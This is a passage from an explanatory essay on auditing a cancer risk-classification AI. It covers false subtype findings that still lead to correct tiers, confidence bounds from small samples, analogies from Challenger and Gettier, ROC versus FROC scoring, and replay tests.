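The results also suggest that the false finding could mislead the stage III patient's doctor, even though her risk tier is right. A doctor who believes she has a p53abn tumour could tell her that chemotherapy raises ten-year survival by about 16 percentage points. Among women with her actual stage, subtype and receptor status, 78.9% were alive after ten years with chemotherapy and 83.8% without it. More of those who had chemotherapy were free of recurrence (74.3% v 60.0%), but neither difference was statistically significant. She might also join the wrong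 trial, since researchers are testing hormone treatment for receptor-positive NSMP tumours and PARP inhibitors for p53abn tumours.

These comparisons by subtype are weaker evidence than the main result. Post and colleagues planned them after the trial had begun, knew the subtype of only 411 of the 660 women, and considered the groups too small to test whether the effect of chemotherapy differed between them. The apparently worse survival of MMRd patients on chemotherapy may be due to chance.

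Several tumours also probably changed subtype between the trial's molecular analyses. The first, *Molecular Classification of the PORTEC-3 Trial for High-Risk Endometrial Cancer*, counted 93 p53abn and 129 NSMP tumours. The later analysis included only one more patient in total, but counted 99 and 122.

PORTEC-3 did not include women like the stage IA patient, so it cannot show how much harm a low-risk woman suffers when she receives both chemotherapy and radiotherapy and needs neither. Every participant had radiotherapy, so the side-effect figures show only what chemotherapy adds and leave out the harm from radiotherapy itself.

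### Using subtype to reduce treatment

A second trial, PORTEC-4a, tested whether knowing the subtype could spare women unnecessary treatment. van den Heerik, Horeweg and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular profile-based adjuvant treatment for women with high-intermediate risk endometrial cancer*, studied 564 women with early cancer. One group received the standard treatment, vaginal brachytherapy. In the other, treatment depended on a profile that combined subtype with a few other markers:

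- Women with a favourable profile, which meant a POLEmut tumour or an NSMP tumour without a mutation in the gene CTNNB1, had no further treatment.
- Women with an intermediate profile, which meant an MMRd tumour or an NSMP tumour with that mutation, had brachytherapy.
- Women with an unfavourable profile had pelvic radiotherapy. Abnormal p53 was enough to put a patient in this group, as was substantial vessel invasion or an excess of the protein L1CAM.

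The profile spared 46% of the women in its group any further treatment. After five years, the cancer had returned in the vagina in 4.5% of the profile group and 1.6% of the standard group. The trial's upper estimate of the difference was 5.3 percentage points, below the 7-point maximum the researchers had set in advance as acceptable.

Among women with a favourable profile, the recurrence rates were 4.1% without treatment and 0.9% with brachytherapy. Brachytherapy therefore seems to have prevented about three-quarters of these recurrences (k ≈ 0.78), but the risk was so low that this was only about three per 100 women. The estimate is very uncertain. Whether preventing three recurrences justifies treating 100 women depends on h.

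Under this scheme, a false p53abn finding would move a woman with a favourable NSMP tumour from no treatment to about five weeks of daily pelvic radiotherapy. That is more treatment than the three sessions of brachytherapy she would have received as standard care without subtype testing. PORTEC-4a supports using subtype to guide treatment, but it did not measure outcomes for women whose tumours were misclassified.

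### Is it safer to over-call?

EndoGov settles ties between rules in favour of the higher tier, which Dai and colleagues describe as "preferring over-treatment to missed high-risk".

There is a good case for that preference. In PORTEC-3, women with p53abn tumours were much more likely to survive ten years if they received chemotherapy. Of all the women in the trial whose cancer came back, half died within about 1.4 years. Most side effects of treatment are far less serious than that.

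The treatment formula can show how far the argument goes. In the earlier illustration, treating a high-risk patient gains 9 points and treating a low-risk patient loses 1.8, so one missed high-risk patient costs as much as five over-treated low-risk patients. If p is the probability that the patient is really high-risk, treatment is worthwhile on average when

9p > 1.8(1 − p)

which means when p is above one in six. A doctor who is seriously unsure should therefore often treat. But a rule that always chooses the higher tier does so even when the probability is only 2%, and the harm adds up if there are many low-risk patients.

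As the rules are listed, the tie-break matters mainly for MMRd tumours. A stage IB tumour has, by definition, grown deep into the muscle, so an MMRd tumour at that stage matches rules for both "intermediate" and "high-intermediate" risk. Applying the tie-break changes the recommendation from considering brachytherapy to giving pelvic radiotherapy. The current guidelines put such a tumour in the intermediate tier if it is low-grade and has not invaded many vessels.

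EndoGov also over-called patients when no rules were tied. It gave the wrong tier to 22 patients on its soft path, which handles cases that no high-priority rule decides. All 22 had NSMP tumours, and the two NSMP rules can't conflict because they cover different patients.

| Correct tier | Tier assigned | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Intermediate | 9 |
| Low | High-intermediate | 7 |
| Intermediate | High-intermediate | 3 |
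| High-intermediate | High | 1 |
| High-intermediate | Intermediate | 2 |

Dai and colleagues count 16 over-classifications, but that covers only the low-risk patients. By their own breakdown, 20 of the 22 errors were upward.

Under the current guidelines, doctors would consider brachytherapy for the nine low-risk patients in the intermediate tier and generally recommend pelvic radiotherapy for the seven in the high-intermediate tier. Some of those seven might still avoid radiotherapy, because ESGO's pocket edition allows doctors to consider no treatment in that tier, especially if the tumour is low-grade, has not invaded many vessels and has not reached the lymph nodes.

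Preferring the higher tier also does little to prevent the most dangerous errors. In the external test, nearly all of EndoGov's errors left high-risk patients in too low a tier. A tie-break cannot help when the system misses abnormal p53 and the p53abn rule never fires.

Acting early on a warning sign does not always help, even when the sign is real. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in women treated for ovarian cancer. Restarting treatment as soon as a blood marker rose did not improve survival compared with waiting for symptoms or other clinical signs of relapse.

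Doctors can also repeat the test instead of choosing between two tiers on doubtful evidence. Dai and colleagues suggest p53 staining as a cheap check when the system has inferred the subtype from RNA. For a low-risk patient with an unexpected p53abn result, another test would do far less harm than unnecessary chemotherapy.

### A correct label can misstate the risk

A system can also mislead doctors when it correctly identifies the most likely subtype, because a single label doesn't show how likely the alternatives are. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical patient with chest pain. An AI model gives five possible causes, each with its own risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days.

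| Cause | Probability | 30-day risk |
|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux or similar | 52% | 0.1% |
| Muscle or joint pain | 18% | 0.1% |
| Heart attack or unstable angina | 18% | 15% |
| Blood clot in the lung | 8% | 10% |
| Tear in the aorta | 4% | 50% |

Reflux is the most likely cause, so a system that reports only one label is right to choose it. A doctor who then looks up the risk for reflux will find 0.1%. But the patient's overall risk is the average of the five risks, weighted by their probabilities:

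52% × 0.1% + 18% × 0.1% + 18% × 15% + 8% × 10% + 4% × 50% ≈ 5.6%

Humpherys and Jones distinguish two errors here. First, the reflux label leaves out the 30% chance of a serious cause. The doctor then estimates the patient's risk as if the patient definitely had reflux, when reflux is only probable.

The same calculation works for tumour subtypes. Suppose the stage IA patient's tumour is 80% likely to be NSMP, with a 4% risk of recurrence, and 20% likely to be p53abn, with a 40% risk. The label NSMP correctly gives the most likely subtype, but her overall risk is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 40% = 11.2%. That is above the illustrative treatment threshold of 10%, while the 4% risk for NSMP alone is well below it. If NSMP were 90% likely, her overall risk would be 7.6%, and the label would lead to the right decision.

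Humpherys and Jones give a condition under which the label is enough. If q is the probability of the most likely state, the label and the full calculation must lead to the same decision whenever

distance from the label's risk to the threshold > (1 − q) × largest difference in risk from another state

At 80% certainty, the distance is 6 points and the right-hand side is 0.2 × 36 = 7.2, so the label might mislead. At 90%, the right-hand side falls to 3.6 and the label is safe. For the stage III patient, the exact probabilities don't matter if her risk is above the threshold under either subtype.

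EndoGov's decision does not reflect this uncertainty. When a high-priority rule applies, the system sets its confidence to 100%, even if it inferred the subtype from RNA. A doubtful p53abn finding then looks as certain as one from direct testing, unless the doctor checks where it came from.

Reporting probabilities would help only if they were accurate for the patients in question. In another hypothetical example, Humpherys and Jones describe a breast-imaging model that gives a lesion a 70% chance of belonging in the "probably benign" category and a 30% chance of belonging in a more suspicious one. In a clinic with more suspicious lesions, the correct figures for the same image would be 28% and 72%.

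The risk assigned to each subtype must also fit the patient. The PORTEC-3 recurrence rates for p53abn tumours come from women with high-risk cancer, many at stage III. A woman with a small, low-grade p53abn tumour may have a much lower risk, so applying those rates to her could lead to over-treatment even if the subtype is correct.

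## Can such coincidences ever be relied on?

A right label after a false trigger is some evidence that the next false trigger will also end well, but usually weak evidence. It becomes strong if a stable cause links the false finding to the correct decision and someone has tested that link in other patients. Dai and colleagues warn against extrapolating from their 12 cases but give only a brief reason. In full, the argument has four premises:

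1. The label was right only because the tier for the false finding matched the tier the patient should have had.
2. Nothing in the system checked that the two tiers matched.
3. Whether they match depends on the case mix and the rules.
4. The case mix and the rules change.

A record of correct labels after past false triggers doesn't, by itself, justify trusting the label after the next one. That label may well be correct, but the record gives little reason to expect it.

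The first premise can be challenged, because a true finding sometimes supports the same label as the false one. The second premise holds for EndoGov by design, because its validator takes the subtype on the form as given. To check whether the true subtype leads to the same tier, the validator would need the true subtype, and it could then correct the form.

There is some evidence for the other two. In the external cohort, which had the same rules but different patients, only 5 of 20 wrong subtypes ended in the right tier, though most of those errors were missed triggers. Changing the rules can also create or remove a match, as with the grade 3 NSMP tumour, which falls in different tiers under EndoGov's rules and the 2025 guidelines. Dai and colleagues estimate that a guideline update would take three to five person-days, and it could change which errors matter even if the detector stayed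 the same.

One objection is that patients care only about outcomes, and this is mostly true of a woman who received the right treatment even though the computer misread her tumour. But a hospital deciding whether to keep using the system is choosing for future patients, so past outcomes help only if they predict future ones.

The hospital can test this by looking at past patients in whom the true finding and the likely false one call for different tiers. For a detector that confuses NSMP with p53abn, these are mainly women with early, low-grade NSMP tumours. If the final labels are accurate in a large group of these women, that result alone is good grounds for relying on the labels. High accuracy among women with advanced cancer is almost no evidence of accuracy in this group.

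### What 12 cases can show

Suppose each false trigger has the same unknown probability p of ending in the wrong label. The chance that 12 in a row end in the right one is (1 − p)¹². The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)¹² = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 22%

Twelve correct labels out of 12 are therefore compatible with a system that fails after more than one false trigger in five. If one of the 12 labels was wrong, as Dai and colleagues' results section implies, the bound comes from

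(1 − p)¹² + 12p(1 − p)¹¹ = 0.05

and rises to about 34%.

These figures combine three different mistakes. A false POLE finding could lead doctors to withhold treatment, while a false p53abn finding could lead them to give too much, so each mistake is worth examining separately.

| False finding | Cases | Upper bound on the failure rate if every label was right |
|---|---|---|
| p53abn | 8 | 31% |
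| MMRd | 3 | 63% |
| POLEmut | 1 | 95% |
| All three together | 12 | 22% |

The single POLE case rules out almost nothing.

Bringing the bound below 5% would take 59 false triggers without a wrong label, and bringing it below 1% would take 299. EndoGov reported abnormal p53 in 8 of 188 NSMP patients. At that rate, a hospital would have to test about 7,000 NSMP patients to collect 299 false p53abn triggers.

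The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and come from the same population as future patients. If a single quirk of the data produced several of the eight false p53abn findings, they amount to fewer than eight independent trials, and the true bound is higher. None of the bounds applies to a hospital with a different case mix.

The physicist Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger disaster, discusses the same limit. NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one, so no realistic number of successful flights could have confirmed it. After *n* flights without a loss, we can conclude only that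 the risk per flight is probably lower than about 1 in *n*.

Feynman added that if the risk is not so small, flights will show troubles and near failures well before there have been enough disasters to count. The same applies to a detector. Among these patients, counting false triggers gives evaluators 12 cases to learn from, while counting wrong final labels gives them at most one.

### The same errors among other patients

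Eight false p53abn findings in 188 NSMP patients is a rate of 4.3%. Suppose a hospital uses the system on 1,000 NSMP patients, 60% of them low-risk, and the detector makes this mistake equally often at every level of risk. The expected numbers are

false triggers: 1,000 × 8/188 ≈ 43

over-treated patients: 43 × 0.6 ≈ 26

These 26 women would be candidates for treatment they do not need, even though the detector is just as accurate as it was in the study. The number would be about 9 at a referral centre where 20% of NSMP patients are low-risk, and about 38 where 90% are.

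This forecast is weak because it assumes that the errors are independent of risk, and the study's counts suggest that they were not. Of the 188 NSMP patients, 143 took the soft path, where the NSMP rules never output "high". Of the 45 on the hard path, one had the false POLE finding, so at most 44 NSMP patients, or 23%, could have belonged in the high tier. If the eight false p53abn findings had fallen on NSMP patients at random, the chance of all eight falling within that group would have been less than 1 in 100,000, and the chance of at least seven less than 1 in 4,000.

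So if the reported matches are real, luck alone is a poor explanation for them. The detector may make this mistake mainly in patients with advanced cancer, which would mean low-risk patients are safer than the forecast implies. Or the reference tier may depend on the false finding. If someone derived a patient's reference tier from the same biomarker entry that set off the trigger, the two would agree however low her real risk was, and the match would be worthless as evidence. The published figures are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

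Even the favourable explanation leaves considerable uncertainty. If none of the roughly 144 NSMP patients outside the high tier had a false p53abn finding, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such findings in that group would be about 2.1%. At that rate, about 12 of the 600 low-risk women in the example would be over-treated.

### When the match has a stable cause

A false finding can keep leading to the right label for a systematic reason. At the parcel depot, the X-ray detector might mistake gas canisters for batteries because both are metal cylinders. If customers send no other metal cylinders, every such mistake correctly sends the parcel by road. The depot could rely on this for years, until a customer starts sending steel vacuum flasks, which are also metal cylinders but are safe to fly.

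Something similar could be true of endometrial cancer. An aggressive NSMP tumour might spread early and also have a pattern of gene activity that resembles p53abn. The false finding and the high tier would then have the same cause, and doctors would see few false triggers in low-risk women. This is only a guess about the biology, but a hospital could test it in three steps:

- Compare the rate of false p53abn findings in low-risk and high-risk NSMP patients. A common cause should make it much lower in the low-risk group.
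- Have specialists assign the reference tiers from separate test results, without seeing the entries that the system used.
- Repeat the comparison at a hospital with a different case mix and different laboratory methods.

If the low-risk rate stays close to zero in a large sample at both hospitals, the hospital can reasonably expect few such errors. It should still repeat the test when the rules change. The car that reports pedestrians as red lights has a very stable match, but the same network fails as soon as it has to follow the ambulance's rule.

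### Stopped clocks and miscounted audiences

Philosophers have long asked whether a belief that is true by luck counts as knowledge. Bertrand Russell's example was a person who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time. The person's belief is true, but it isn't knowledge, because the same glance ten minutes later would have produced a false belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* credits Russell with making explicit in 1948 the general point that a belief true by luck isn't knowledge.

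Philosophers call a belief *safe* if it could not easily have been false when formed in the same way. One way to judge a system is to apply this test to a final label, by considering similar patients whom the system would have handled in the same way. If their labels would also have been right, the first patient's correct label is more than luck.

A belief can be true by coincidence even when it rests on good evidence. Many philosophers had defined knowledge as justified true belief, meaning a true belief held for good reasons. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, gave two counterexamples. In one, Smith has strong evidence that his friend Jones owns a Ford, and no idea where his friend Brown is. Picking a city at random, Smith infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. In fact Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens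 to be in Barcelona. Smith's conclusion is true and he has good reasons for it, but it isn't knowledge.

EndoGov's rules have the same either-or form. For a tumour without a POLE mutation or mismatch repair deficiency, the tier is high if p53 is abnormal or the cancer is at stage III or above. When the system wrongly reports abnormal p53 in a stage III patient, the false finding corresponds to Jones's Ford and the stage to Brown's whereabouts. But Smith doesn't know where Brown is, while EndoGov has the stage on its form. The high tier therefore has a sound basis that Smith's conclusion lacks, even if the log records the p53abn rule.

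Michael Clark published an early reply to Gettier, also in 1963. As Alvin Goldman describes it in *A Causal Theory of Knowing* (1967), Clark required every ground for a belief to be true, and every ground for those grounds. This rules out knowledge in the case of Smith, whose conclusion rests on a falsehood about Jones, and in the case of the stopped clock, if the person assumes it is running. Philosophers call the requirement a ban on false lemmas, where a lemma is an intermediate step in an argument. An auditor who adopted it would credit a correct label only if every intermediate result behind it was also correct.

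That is probably too strict. In a 2005 example from Ted Warfield, a speaker counts 53 people in the audience and concludes that 100 handouts will be enough. The speaker has counted one person twice, so there are only 52. The premise is false, but it seems absurd to deny that the speaker knows there are enough handouts.

Most people seem to accept that someone can gain knowledge by reasoning from a false belief in cases of this kind. In *Knowledge From Falsehood*, Turri tested similar inferences, such as someone believing that an actress's green dress is blue and concluding that it is not red. Participants judged the premise to be false and unknown, but still said that the person knew the conclusion. Their answers show how people use the word "know", but not that a particular false step is safe to ignore.

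Philosophers disagree about why the handout case differs from Gettier's. Martin Montminy argues in *Knowledge Despite Falsehood* (2014) that the false premise is not essential, because a nearby truth supports the conclusion. In the handout case, that truth is that there are fewer than 100 people in the room, which the speaker's count also supports. Montminy also discusses a person who believes that a secretary mentioned a Monday appointment on Friday, when the secretary actually mentioned it on Thursday. The person still knows about the appointment, because it only matters that the secretary mentioned it. Baggio, in *Knowledge from Falsehoods Reconsidered*, agrees that a person can know a conclusion without knowing the premise it came from, but rejects the usual explanation, which relies on the reasons available to that person.

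An auditor can use the contrast without settling this dispute, by asking what reason each person would still have to believe the conclusion after learning that the premise is false. If the speaker learns that the audience is not exactly 53, the count must still be roughly right, whereas Smith has no reason left to believe his conclusion once he learns that Jones owns no Ford.

The two cancer patients differ in the same way. Under the 2025 guidelines, any stage III tumour is high-risk unless it is POLEmut. If the system reports an NSMP tumour as p53abn, the subtype is wrong, but it correctly implies that the tumour is not POLEmut. Together with the stage, that is enough to classify the patient as high-risk. A patient with a low-grade stage IA tumour that has grown into the muscle and has no POLE mutation could be low-risk with NSMP or high-risk with p53abn, so her label depends on the false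 part of the finding.

A hospital that relies on the weaker truth, that the tumour is not POLEmut, must test separately how well the detector establishes it. A detector that often confuses NSMP with p53abn may still be very good at telling both from POLEmut. If so, confusing the two at stage III is like the speaker's miscount, because both belong in the high tier. If the detector also misreports POLEmut tumours as p53abn, it will put some stage III patients in the high tier when the guidelines call their risk uncertain.

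Numerical steps are easier to check. The depot's scale can read 13 kilograms for a 12-kilogram parcel without affecting the route, because the limit is 30. An error is harmless if it is smaller than the distance to the limit, and an engineer can measure how large the scale's errors get. Tumour subtypes have no such margin, because p53abn and NSMP are categories rather than quantities. Whether a false p53abn finding does harm therefore depends only on the rules and the patient's other findings.

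### Redundancy protects in one direction

Engineers often build systems with overlapping safeguards so that one faulty part does not cause a failure, so a right label after a wrong step may show that the design works. This fairly describes the six patients whose POLEmut or p53abn tumours EndoGov missed but who reached the right tier by another route. It also fits a false p53abn finding at stage III, where the stage rule would have given the same answer.

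An engineer can check for this kind of protection by deleting the suspect finding and running the rules again. If the label stays the same, the engineer should check whether the remaining support comes from separate evidence, because two tests on the same mislabelled tissue sample can both be wrong for the same reason. The stage III patient passes if her stage comes from a reliable surgical and pathology record. A low-risk patient with a false p53abn finding fails the first check because nothing else in her record supports a high tier.

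Redundancy that catches missed findings can also make false alarms more common. Suppose two detectors make independent errors, and each misses 5% of real abnormalities and reports an abnormality in 4% of patients who have none. The system's overall rates of missed abnormalities and false alarms depend on how it combines the two detectors' outputs.

| The system reports an abnormality if | Real abnormalities missed | False alarms among unaffected patients |
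|---|---|---|
| One detector reports it (no second detector) | 5% | 4% |
| Either detector reports it | 0.25% | 7.8% |
| Both detectors report it | 9.75% | 0.16% |

EndoGov's rules for the high tier mostly work like the second row, since abnormal p53, advanced stage and aggressive histology can each put a patient there. An extra rule can catch a high-risk patient whom the others miss, but it cannot remove a low-risk patient whom another rule has put in the high tier. Keeping her out requires a confirming test, as in the third row, which makes missed cases more common. A hospital could limit these misses by asking for confirmation only when an unexpected p53abn finding is the sole reason for a high tier.

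### Why near misses look like successes

People often treat a narrow escape as a reason to be less cautious. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. A false trigger that ends in the right label fits this definition when only luck made the tiers match.

In their first study, participants, including students and NASA employees and contractors, rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both clearly higher than the one who had failed.

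A second set of studies looked at how people act after a near miss. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed all participants the same failure data but told only one group about earlier near misses. That group tended to choose the riskier option. They felt less at risk, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

Some increase in confidence can be reasonable. For example, 12 matches out of 12 rule out a failure rate of 50%. But a feeling of safety isn't based on such a calculation, and it can grow well beyond what 12 cases justify.

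In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to take precautions. The research dealt with hazards such as hurricanes, so it is only indirect evidence about doctors and AI systems.

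In their discussion, Dai and colleagues call the correct final labels that followed false triggers a coincidence and warn of over-treatment. In their results, however, they say these labels show that "governance validation partially buffers upstream detection errors". The validator cannot detect a false subtype, so any buffering must have come from the patients' other findings or from luck.

Feynman found the same kind of reasoning at NASA. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and on several flights hot gas had eroded them, which the design did not allow for. In judging whether Challenger was safe to launch, officials noted that the erosion on an earlier flight had reached only a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep, so they claimed a safety factor of three.

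Feynman compared the erosion of the space shuttle's O-rings to a beam in a new bridge cracking a third of the way through under the load it was designed to carry. The design has failed even though the bridge is still standing, and nobody can call the uncracked two-thirds a safety margin without knowing what caused the crack and how far it might grow. NASA had a formula for predicting the erosion, but some of the measurements it was fitted to were twice as high as the curve. The erosion also varied from flight to flight for reasons nobody understood. Feynman wrote that surviving it once was like surviving the first shot in Russian roulette, which gives little assurance about the next.

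He wrote after the disaster, when the danger was easy to see, but his argument would have been just as good if Challenger had landed safely. Until engineers can explain a fault, they can't be sure how severe it could become, however many flights have landed safely despite it. A false trigger is easier to investigate than a damaged seal, because an engineer can rerun the rules with the correct subtype for every kind of patient and list those whose tier would change.

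Feynman also described how changing a definition can remove faults from the record. When cracks appeared in the turbine blades of the shuttle's main engines, the FAA, the American aviation regulator, counted a cracked blade as a failure. NASA came to count only blades that had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Similarly, an evaluation that counts only wrong final labels omits false triggers that produce correct ones.

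## How should an audit score the outcome and the steps separately?

This problem arose in radiology long before it arose in AI. A radiologist who reads a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, decides whether to recall the woman for more tests and marks the area that looks suspicious. If the radiologist overlooks a tumour and marks healthy tissue in the same breast, the standard way of scoring radiologists counts this as a success, because the decision to recall her is right even though the finding behind it is false.

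### Scoring the place as well as the answer

The standard method is *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) analysis. The reader gives each image a single rating, say from 1 to 5, for how likely it is to show disease somewhere. Researchers then try each rating as a cut-off, calculate the shares of diseased and healthy images it would flag, and plot one share against the other. The area under the resulting curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect reader.

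In *free-response* (FROC) scoring, the reader marks every suspicious spot and rates each mark separately. A mark is a hit only if it is close to a real lesion. *The FROC paradigm and visual search*, a book chapter by Dev Chakraborty, who helped develop the method, defines two measures for the marks at or above a given rating:

lesion localisation fraction = (marks close to a lesion) / (all lesions)

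non-lesion localisation fraction = (marks not close to any lesion) / (all images)

The name comes from 1961 hearing experiments in which listeners pressed a button whenever they heard a tone in background noise, without knowing how many tones to expect.

Suppose two readers each examine 100 images, 50 of which show one tumour, and put at most one mark on each image. Both flag 40 of the images with a tumour and 10 of those without. Reader A marks the tumour itself in 38 of the 40, while reader B does so in only 24.

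| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased images flagged | 80% | 80% |
| Healthy images flagged | 20% | 20% |
| Lesion localisation fraction | 38/50 = 76% | 24/50 = 48% |
| Non-lesion localisation fraction | 12/100 = 0.12 | 26/100 = 0.26 |

At this cut-off, ROC scoring uses only the first two rows, which show no difference between the readers. The 16 images that Reader B flagged but marked in the wrong place belong in the lower left cell of the four-cell table, where the step is wrong and the label is right. Because ROC scoring mixes these cases with real detections, researchers need more readers and more images to tell a skilled reader from an unskilled one.

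FROC scoring needs a rule for how close a mark must be to a lesion to count as a hit. For round lesions, Chakraborty suggests imagining two coins the size of the lesion, one centred on the lesion and one on the mark. The mark is a hit if the coins touch or overlap. For a 10-millimetre lesion, that allows up to 10 millimetres between their centres. In less clear cases, he recommends asking a radiologist who is not taking part in the study.

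### The dispute over FROC

In 2008, David Gur and Howard Rockette questioned how well FROC studies suit the evaluation of imaging systems. Chakraborty (2009), in *Counterpoint to "Performance Assessment of Diagnostic Systems Under the FROC Paradigm"*, answered that ROC scoring can credit a radiologist who is "right for the wrong reason". The patient is then harmed twice, because the cancer keeps growing and a surgeon takes a biopsy from the wrong place. Chakraborty also disputed that ROC results are closer to clinical reality. Computer aids for reading mammograms had looked promising in ROC studies, but some large clinical trials did not confirm the benefit.

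He conceded that researchers have to choose how close a mark must be to a lesion to count as correct, and that it is unclear how to combine lesions of different clinical importance, or several views of the same breast, into one score.

In their reply, *Performance Assessments of Diagnostic Systems Under the FROC Paradigm*, Gur and Rockette accepted that FROC can be statistically powerful when location matters, but objected to treating it as the best method for every study. They argued that researchers should start from a clinical question and pick a method that answers it, and that statistical power is a reason to prefer a method only if it does.

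The choice of score can change a study's conclusion. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* (2019), radiologists read mammograms with no limit on recalls and with target recall rates of 15% and 10%. Their ROC scores differed significantly between the three conditions (p = 0.003), but a score based on FROC data did not (p = 0.403). Both results can be correct because the ROC score measures whether readers recall the right women, while the FROC-based score also measures whether they find the lesions.

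Gur and Rockette's principle seems right, and for most mammography it favours scoring the location, because the mark guides the tests that follow. It also gives an auditor a reason to score an intermediate result whenever someone acts on it. In staged AI systems, an auditor has a reason to score the intermediate result even if nobody looks at it, because the same false finding in another patient could change that patient's label.

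Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, compared a commercial AI system with 1,258 British readers, using mammograms of 1,200 breasts, 318 of them with cancer. Scored by breast alone, the AI had an AUC of 0.942 and the readers averaged 0.878. When a hit also had to be in the correct place, these fell to 0.929 and 0.851. The AI still scored higher, but the readers' average fell more.

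The AI correctly recalled 282 of the cancerous breasts, but in five of them, fewer than 2%, it missed a tumour or scored it too low. In one case, it gave a 17-millimetre tumour a score of 7, below the recall threshold of 10. Only 9% of the human readers missed that tumour. The AI gave a score of 15 to an area behind the nipple that few or no human readers had marked, and the woman might have had an unnecessary biopsy there. Lunit, which makes the AI, funded the study, though Taib and colleagues state that the company had no involvement in producing it.

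### An audit in five steps

The same approach works for any system whose intermediate results an auditor can inspect:

1. List the intermediate results that can change the final label or that people act on. Obtain a reference label for each from a source that the system did not use.
2. Obtain a reference label for the final decision too, and place every run in the four-cell table. Use a separate table for each intermediate result.
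3. Calculate the error rate of each stage and the share of correct final labels that followed a wrong step.
4. Repeat the calculation for each risk tier.
5. Rerun some of the cases with altered intermediate results.

If *a* is the number of runs with both step and label right, *b* the number with only the step right, *c* the number with only the label right and *d* the number with both wrong, then among *N* runs

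accuracy = (a + c) / N

error rate of the stage = (c + d) / N

share of correct labels that followed a wrong step = c / (a + c)

share of wrong steps that were masked = c / (c + d)

In an invented set of 200 patients, 100 are low-risk, with early NSMP tumours, and 100 are high-risk, 60 with advanced NSMP tumours and 40 with p53abn tumours. Two systems each label a patient "high" if p53 is abnormal or the cancer is advanced, and "low" otherwise. Every subtype error is a false p53abn finding. System A also misreads the stage of six patients.

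| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Subtype right, tier right (*a*) | 188 | 170 |
| Subtype right, tier wrong (*b*) | 6 | 0 |
| Subtype wrong, tier right (*c*) | 2 | 20 |
| Subtype wrong, tier wrong (*d*) | 4 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Error rate for subtype | 3% | 15% |
| Correct tiers that followed a wrong subtype | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Wrong subtypes that were masked | 33% | 67% |
| Accuracy among low-risk patients | 95% | 90% |
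| Accuracy among high-risk patients | 95% | 100% |

Both systems assign the right tier to 190 patients, but System B gets the subtype wrong five times as often. System A got the subtype right but the tier wrong for the six patients in its second row, so the error must come from another step or from the rules. A separate table for cancer stage would show that System A misread the stage for all six.

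The breakdown by tier shows that the two systems are equally accurate only for this mix of cases. At a hospital where 90% of patients are low-risk, System A would still be right 95% of the time, but System B would be right only 91% of the time (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 100%). At a referral centre where 90% are high-risk, System B would be right 99% of the time.

System B has the higher error rate for subtype, but whether it does more harm than System A depends on the mix of patients. Suppose that one missed high-risk patient is as bad as five over-treated low-risk patients, as in the earlier illustration. Among the 200 patients, System A over-treats five and misses five, for a total harm of 5 + 25 = 30, while System B over-treats ten, for a total of 10. Among 1,000 patients of whom 900 are low-risk, the totals are 45 + 25 = 70 for System A and 90 for System B. A hospital therefore needs the results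 by tier and its own case mix to choose between them.

### Two replay tests

The four-cell table shows which errors occurred together, but not whether one caused the other. An auditor can test this by changing an intermediate result and running the later stages again.

One test is to replace the false trigger with the true value. In System B, correcting the 30 false p53abn findings changes ten tiers from "high" to "low", which confirms that the false findings caused those ten errors. The other 20 tiers stay "high" because the cancer is advanced.

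A correct label that stays the same when the true value replaces a false finding may still have rested entirely on that finding. If the rules are sound and every other finding is correct, the true value must produce the correct label, so a label that was already correct cannot change. A correct label that becomes wrong points to a second error that had cancelled out the first, or to a fault in the rules. The deletion test described earlier is a better check for whether a correct label has other support. In System B, all 20 masked cases pass it, so their tiers came after a wrong step but did not depend on it.

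The other test puts the same false trigger into cases where it could do harm. If an auditor enters "p53abn" for the 100 low-risk patients, all 100 tiers change to "high". The result is the same for both systems because they share a rule. To estimate the harm in practice, the auditor multiplies it by how often each detector makes the mistake among low-risk patients:

expected over-treatment = (rate of the false trigger in the group) × (share of labels that it changes)

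The rate is 4% for System A and 10% for System B. It would rise if a new scanner or laboratory method made the detector worse, and the insertion test shows that no later stage would limit the damage.

EndoGov's published rules are simple enough that an auditor can run this test on paper, using the earlier table of tiers for stage III and stage IA patients. Based on that table, the auditor should insert a false p53abn finding into early, low-grade NSMP cases and a false POLE finding into high-risk cases.

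In a related experiment, Dai and colleagues added misleading evidence of high-risk tissue to the cases of all 48 POLEmut patients, and none of the predictions changed. This confirms that a true POLE finding overrides false evidence of lower priority. The same priority would let a false POLE finding override true evidence of high risk, but they report no test of that.

The inserted finding should look like a real mistake. In EndoGov, the auditor should copy the recorded source and confidence of an actual false trigger as well as its subtype, in case a later stage uses them. If the later stages include a language model, the model's answer may vary between runs, so the auditor should run each replay several times and compare the results with repeated runs in which nothing was altered.

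### When the reference label is uncertain

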